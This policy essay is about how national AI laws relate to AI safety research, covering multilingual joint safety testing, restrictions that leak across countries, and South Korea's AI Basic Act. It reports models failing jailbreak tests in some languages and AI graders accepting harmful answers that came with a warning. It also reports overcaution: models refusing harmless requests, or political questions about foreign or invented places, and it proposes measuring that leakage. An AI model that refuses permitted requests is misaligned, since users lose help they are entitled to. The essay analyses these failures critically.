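National AI safety institutes have tested models together since late 2024. In the first pilot, according to NIST, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran one Llama model on three benchmarks, including one that measured its abilities in 14 languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports on later safety tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore led the work, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants added over 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

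On average, human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all stayed within about 10–15% of it. The models were weakest on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, English answers were worse than those in the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

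An AI model also graded the answers, and it disagreed with the human annotators in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Often the AI grader accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. These disagreement rates are as large as the gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so a regulator who relied on automated grading alone could easily miss the gap or find one that doesn't exist. The results come mostly from single runs on 2024-generation models, and newer models may do better.

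The exercise applied the same criteria in every language, and *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) likewise uses a single policy. This tests whether a model meets one standard everywhere, but not whether it follows local law. In the Cantonese part of the exercise, for example, annotators judged answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts about malicious uses stopped making sense under Canadian law. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) comes closer to a national test, because it records whether an answer creates a risk specific to one country's culture, law or politics.

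Singapore also organized a regional exercise on cultural bias, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Fifty-four experts from nine Asian countries tested four models in November 2024, using English and a language of their own country. They posed as ordinary users rather than attackers. Annotators confirmed bias in 1,335 of the 2,209 answers they submitted, and 86.1% of the confirmed cases needed only one prompt. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were especially effective at eliciting bias.

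Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the confirmed cases, but this isn't a failure rate, since the experts may have tried harder or written better prompts in their own languages. The choice of topics may be the more lasting result. The Indian experts, for example, added caste to the list of priorities.

A second exercise, in January 2026, covered 14 countries and tested whether apps leaked confidential data. Apps leaked protected data more often in regional languages than in English under three of the four kinds of attack, according to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026).

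The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published the brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which cites the 2024 exercise as evidence of cultural blind spots. The institutes' network has moved on to AI agents, the subject of UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

### Restrictions that leak

A model can apply a country's restriction too broadly in two ways. It can refuse harmless requests within that country, as when a chatbot that may not discuss Brazilian candidates also refuses to help with a student council election in Recife. It can also apply the restriction in other countries.

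*Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to measure something similar. A researcher puts a country in the user's profile, asks for something unrelated, such as a story about a useless superpower, and counts how often the country turns up in the answer. The comparison is the same prompt without a profile. Developers could count refusals in the same way:

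*leakage = refusal rate with the country − refusal rate without it*

If a model refuses 10 of 1,000 harmless questions without a location and 60 of them with "Location: India", the leakage is 5 percentage points. The questions have to be close to the forbidden ones, or the test will not detect any leakage. *BabelSafe* (2026) creates such questions by rewriting a prohibited prompt so that it keeps the suspicious words but asks for something legal.

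The best evidence that training a model for one country changes its answers about others comes from the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Chinese models refused roughly a quarter of the political requests set in foreign democracies or invented places, while American models refused none. No Chinese rule protects an invented government, so training for China probably made these models more cautious about politics in general. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) provides weaker evidence. It found the most refusals for questions set in China and Russia and the fewest for those set in the United States and France. But models that refused often for one country also did so for the others, which suggests that refusals depended more on each developer's safety training than on national law.

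Developers have good reason to prefer a layer, such as an instruction that appears only in Brazilian conversations, to a separately trained national model. The instruction can't affect a user in Canada, whereas further training can change the model's behavior in unintended ways. If the developer later builds a global model from the national one, the restrictions may also carry over.

### Which laws deserve compliance

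All of these methods work equally well for good and bad laws. Those who think developers should generally obey local law argue that a parliament has more right to decide than a company in San Francisco because a parliament answers to its voters. A developer that obeys Germany's ban on Holocaust denial also can't easily tell India that only the developer's own rules count. Refusing also harms bystanders if the government responds by blocking the chatbot. OpenAI reasons similarly in its Model Spec, which links obedience to local law with universal access to AI.

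The opposing view is that a majority can vote to silence or endanger a minority, and that human rights exist partly to prevent this. On this view, a developer that builds the filter takes part in the harm. The democratic argument also doesn't apply to governments that never hold free elections, such as that of the UAE, which hopes for a chatbot that supports its monarchy.

In an example from Albergotti that tests both views, a country prohibits promoting LGBTQ content, and ChatGPT tells a user who asks about gay rights that the request violates the law. If the country holds free elections and most voters support the ban, the argument from democracy seems to favor compliance.

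The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, however, which most countries have joined, permits limits on speech only if they are set by law and necessary for a purpose such as public order or public morals. The government would cite public morals, but in 2012 the UN committee that monitors the treaty found that Russia had violated the rights of a woman it had fined for displaying posters near a school, one of which called homosexuality normal. By that standard the ban is unlawful, regardless of how many people voted for it.

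The developer's choice still depends on what the ban demands, which could vary widely. If a student asks for an essay in favor of same-sex marriage, the chatbot could decline and name the law responsible. The law shouldn't deny the student that essay, but the student knows what is missing and can look elsewhere. A developer could reasonably accept this restriction to keep the rest of the service available.

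A gay 15-year-old who writes about suicide needs reassurance and a helpline, even if an official would call the reassurance "promotion" of homosexuality. The Model Spec allows this, because OpenAI's models still provide safety-critical information where its red lines require it. If the government wants the chatbot to call homosexuality a disease, the developer should refuse, because the user would get a false answer and have no way to tell. The developer should also refuse to hand over the names of people who asked about gay rights, because doing so would help persecute them.

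So the democratic argument can justify some silence, if the chatbot is open about it, but not lying to users or informing on them. Brazil's election rule passes this test easily because it treats all candidates alike, doesn't punish voters, and leaves the same information available elsewhere. A law that forbade the chatbot from telling users it was withholding information would fail, because they would mistake a censored answer for a complete one. OpenAI's February policy doesn't address that case, and withdrawing the feature would be more honest than complying with such a law.

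The weak point is that the developer has money at stake when it judges a government's demand. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and Albergotti notes that Abu Dhabi may be crucial as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seeks another $50 billion. OpenAI notifies users of individual omissions, but outsiders can't see what a government asked for or what the company turned down. Google has published counts of governments' requests to remove content since 2010. Developers could do the same for demands about their models' output, and also publish the text of each demand and their response.

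## Whether AI safety research neglects these regimes

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing harm, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse certain requests or monitoring what they do. Critics, several of them African, argue that the field overlooks much of the world. Applied to laws such as India's or Brazil's, the criticism could mean four different things:

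- Few safety researchers work in these countries.
- Safety research seldom cites their laws.
- Researchers seldom test models in their languages.
- The laws have little influence on what developers treat as safe behavior.

AI safety research may have few researchers outside the West, test few languages other than English, or pay little attention to non-Western regulation, and any of these can be true without the others. For example, a researcher in Bengaluru may study only English jailbreaks, while one in Washington may spend years on Chinese regulation.

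### Where researchers work

ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research on emerging technology, counts safety articles by the country of the authors' employers.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all | Among the most-cited tenth | Share of that tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 916 | 16% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 100 | 2% |
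| Singapore | Under 931 | Not in the top ten | 165 | 3% |
| South Korea | Under 931 | Not in the top ten | 99 | 2% |

India's output grew by 1,481% over the period, but only about 4% of its articles are in the most-cited tenth, compared with about 14% for the US and China. ETO picks that tenth separately for each year, so India's late start doesn't explain the gap. Singapore does far better than its size suggests, with more than 17% of its articles in that group. Brazil is not in the top ten on either measure.

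These counts are rough. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a machine-learning model selects the articles using a very broad definition of safety, and the data omit work published only in Chinese, so China's real share is probably higher. The claim that few authors come from these countries is wrong about China and becoming less true of India every year, but it seems right about Brazil.

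Research on bias is more lopsided, although it bears directly on rules such as the fairness clause in India's draft guidance for banks. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 1,145 American authors across 389 papers and substantial underrepresentation of South Asia, Africa and Latin America. China contributed only 1.5% in the general fairness category.

### Which laws they cite

Nobody seems to have counted how often AI safety papers cite Indian, Singaporean or Brazilian law. It wouldn't be hard to search a few thousand papers for the names of 30 laws and compare the results with mentions of the EU's AI Act.

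The closest measurement counts mentions of communities rather than laws. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined six years of published papers and found that none of the 2,182 on safety named Black or African-diaspora communities. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers over that period. However, a typical paper on jailbreaks names no community at all, so the finding may partly reflect how abstract the field is.

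The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to an official summary of the field. Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Singapore were among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel, and India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the forewords. Its overview of regulation lists three places with new legal requirements, the EU, California and South Korea. For China, the overview includes only a voluntary framework on AI safety governance and leaves out the binding measures on generative AI that Chinese companies had followed for more than two years.

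One reason is that the 2026 edition deliberately concentrates on risks from the most capable models, while the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need to learn how risks vary across regions, especially in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

### Which languages they test

Most safety test material is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. According to *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), a separate survey of nearly 300 publications found that even widely used languages other than English received minimal attention and that the gap was growing. The safety institutes' joint tests in ten languages are an exception.

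This claim is the best documented of the four, but it has the least to do with law. India and Singapore write their statutes in English. Asking a model about bombs in Hindi doesn't show whether a bank's chatbot will let a borrower speak to a person.

### What developers count as safety

In 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a document setting out how a company will handle catastrophic risks from its models. Eleven other companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British think tank GovAI. Companies with such frameworks include Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

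Most of these frameworks deal with weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. xAI's covers malicious use and loss of control, and bases its thresholds on scores from tests of dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues point out that existing frameworks give less emphasis to non-consensual intimate images, the harm that led Indonesia and Malaysia to block xAI's Grok. A company could follow a typical framework fully and still release a tool that generates such images.

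Developers also define good behavior outside their frameworks. In its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to operate within local law in every country. No study measures how often an Indian or Brazilian rule changes a model's defaults, and developers rarely give their reasons. Responses have varied in the known cases. X says it restricted Grok worldwide after governments in Asia, Europe and South America objected, while ChatGPT continued to rank Brazilian candidates for months after the country's electoral court banned the practice.

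### The critics' argument

Most of the critics focus on neglected harms and people, and only indirectly on neglected laws. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes model risks, such as an ability to help build biological weapons, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses a system and where. A credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers is a deployment risk. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a country with weak courts, no effective regulator and languages the developer never tested. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and helps draft Kenya's AI policy, accepts that frontier risks are legitimate concerns.

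Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) make a similar argument in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, having found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill, and want development banks and foundations to require an independent evaluation of the AI they pay for. Their own organization, Eticas, carries out such audits and would benefit from this requirement. But they list each case they counted, so anyone who knows of a missing audit can add it.

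They also argue that national AI safety institutes are designed to examine frontier models and have no way to monitor systems already in use. This fairly describes the institutes' main work but understates the range of their testing. The joint exercises covered privacy and ordinary crime, and Singapore's covered cultural bias.

### Evidence against neglect

China is the clearest counterexample to the claim of neglect. Researchers have tested Chinese models for censorship with thousands of prompts, and CSET has translated China's security standard into English. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who co-wrote an analysis of China's companion rules, is also in the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report*.

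Singapore has gone further and helped set the field's agenda. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It drew on earlier lists of priorities, many of them from Western organizations such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, so the meeting's location is weak evidence of where the ideas originated.

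*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) is better evidence than the previous edition. Its contributors include people from India's IT ministry, South Korea's AI Safety Institute, Alibaba and Huawei. Besides weapons and loss of control, its priorities include removing models' ability to "nudify" people, measuring how far models flatter users into harmful beliefs, and identifying vulnerable users while they use a product. Regulators faced the first problem with Grok, and China's measures on AI companions address the other two. An accompanying report on AI agents discusses Chinese and Singaporean governance alongside American and European governance. The main document is presented as a scientific consensus and not a policy document, so it overlaps with the laws in the problems it covers. It doesn't show that researchers test models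 against those laws.

India hosted a global AI summit in February 2026. Earlier summits in Britain, South Korea and France had drawn criticism for how organizers chose participants and how few poorer countries took part, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. The New Delhi declaration had much wider support. Initially, 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organizations signed it. Vikaspedia, an Indian government site, later put the total at 91 countries and organizations.

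Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational" but contained no concrete commitments. Companies separately made two voluntary commitments. Under one, frontier developers and Indian firms will work together to produce evidence for policymakers on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Vaishnaw boasted mainly of more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment, NewsX reports. The summit shows that India can get nearly everyone to attend, but it is weak evidence that safety researchers pay attention to what India's regulators require.

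The Global South now also has an AI safety research network. At its launch, panelists asked for definitions of safety that fit each society, and companies replied that they would struggle to test for these across thousands of languages, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*.

### Why attention is uneven

The most obvious explanation is that safety research centers on catastrophes, while most of the rules in India, Brazil and Singapore concern customers, banks and speech. ETO estimates that only about 2% of AI research is on safety, so a researcher who thinks AI could kill millions has a good reason to work on that risk rather than on loan chatbots.

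A lack of translations explains less of any neglect than one might expect, because translators choose texts that already interest readers. China's rules are in Chinese but have a large English-language literature. India's bank guidance and Singapore's AI guidelines have a smaller one, though both are written in English.

A country's leverage over AI developers probably matters more. People around the world use models from China's leading developers, so a Chinese rule that shapes those models also affects users abroad. A data-protection act in a small market may never change a model, which makes it a poor subject for someone who studies model behavior. If this is right, researchers focus on countries that build powerful models or can fine the companies that build them.

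### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law can help separate these explanations because part of it covers the most powerful models, which safety researchers care about most. If their attention depended only on subject matter, they should know this law well.

The relevant part of the law is Article 32, on "high-performance" AI. It applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the American law firm Cooley (2026). A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. A company above it may face process requirements: managing risks throughout the system's life, protecting users and reporting to the science ministry. The law also applies to foreign companies, some of which face the further process requirement of having a local representative.

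Separate duties apply to "high-impact" AI in critical sectors, whatever the model's size. They include a plan to protect users, human oversight, documentation, and an effort to assess effects on fundamental rights.

The penalties are small. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,300) and apply only if a company ignores an order to correct the problem, according to a Korea Herald report quoted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. The ministry generally won't investigate during the grace period, except in cases of serious social harm. The grace period will last at least a year, and officials have said they may extend it.

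When the law took effect in January 2026, the safety duties may have applied to nobody. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the government believed that no model in the world met the criteria for high-performance AI and that no Korean service yet counted as high-impact. Training compute is only one of the criteria, so a model could pass 10²⁶ operations and still not qualify as high-performance. But a large cluster reaches that figure quickly, so the government will probably have to revisit its view soon, if it hasn't already.

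The *International AI Safety Report* gives South Korea's AI law half a sentence, which mentions the duties for high-impact AI but not those for powerful models, the report's own subject. Anthropic and GovAI both cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules as examples of laws that build on developers' safety frameworks, but neither includes South Korea's. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the Korean law and took effect three weeks earlier.

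This comparison suggests that subject matter isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't prove neglect. The Korean law fits those lists less well because it has developers report to a ministry, whereas SB 53 makes them publish their frameworks. California is also home to most of the companies concerned, and fines under SB 53 go up to $1 million. For these reasons, a researcher with time to read only one of the two laws would sensibly choose California's.

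American policy analysts noticed the Korean law. CSET translated it, and *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticized its compute threshold as blunt and its reporting duties as a substitute for checking performance. The first criticism has become more persuasive as more of developers' improvements come from techniques applied after the initial training. But regulators have to decide whom to watch before anyone has tested the model, and a compute threshold is easy to apply at that stage.

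South Korea's AI Basic Act could be a good opportunity for researchers who want to influence a frontier AI law. Legislators proposed nine amendments to it between June 22 and August 3, 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance. In November, the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Ten days later, the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticized the act for leaving it unclear who has which duties and for lacking procedures to assign blame when an AI system causes an accident by acting on its own (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

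### The position of African states

Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa all have data-protection acts, and a chatbot that falsely accuses a Kenyan of a crime raises much the same legal questions as one that does this to a Brazilian. But these countries have had little say in global discussions of AI safety. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that only 26.8% of the African states they measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. No African country had a dedicated safety institute. The paper proposes one for the continent, along with tests in more than 25 African languages.

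African governments share responsibility. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) argues that even the governments most engaged with AI give safety too little weight, partly because they see it as hindering innovation. It warns that a few actors are now setting up the institutions and standards for advanced AI, which will be hard to change later.

But the answer depends on what counts as safety. If Orembo's deployment risks count, a data-protection act that lets people challenge a wrong credit score is a safety law, and African states have done more on safety than a search for "AI safety" in their strategies would suggest.

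A small country acting alone can't easily get a developer to retrain a model or hand over test results. Orembo suggests a regional institute under the African Union, which would pool scarce experts instead of building 54 separate centers. Kenya already takes part in the international network of safety institutes and has a regulatory sandbox. A regional institute could help gather evidence sooner than it could help enforce rules, because it can test any public chatbot in Swahili or Hausa without the developer's permission.

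More leverage would not always serve users. Segun and colleagues describe how Nigeria sought access to Twitter's systems so it could delete posts it considered inappropriate or anti-government. An African institute that published its tests would be harder to misuse than a private channel between a government and a developer.

### Safety or ordinary compliance

No one has estimated how much harm this neglect causes, but there are examples of harm that better testing could catch. Orembo cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Galdon Clavell and Magaard audited a system that scored 3.9 million children for risk in one Latin American country, and found that in practice it mainly detected poverty. Brookings adds that states with few resources to absorb a shock are likely to suffer most.

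Regulators lose out too, because many of their rules still lack a test or a pass mark, and safety researchers know how to choose a sample size, write a grading rule and check whether an AI grader agrees with people. Researchers could also learn how laws affect models, as ITS Rio did by comparing chatbots' answers before and after Brazil's ban.

Many of these rules are ordinary compliance matters that companies should leave to their lawyers. A programmer can spend an afternoon making a label 5% as high as the video, without help from a safety researcher. Helping models comply more reliably with China's bans on political speech would also be a poor use of anyone's time.

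But some of these rules are hard to meet even for a company that wants to comply. A chatbot has to admit that it is an AI even when the deployer's instructions tell it not to. A bank has to stop an agent before a bad payment goes through, and a companion app has to avoid making a lonely user dependent over weeks of friendly conversation. Safety researchers already study these problems under names such as oversight, control and manipulation. Part of Brazil's election rule is easy to meet, since any developer can make a chatbot refuse to discuss candidates. It is much harder to make one that gives voters useful facts about all the candidates without favoring any.
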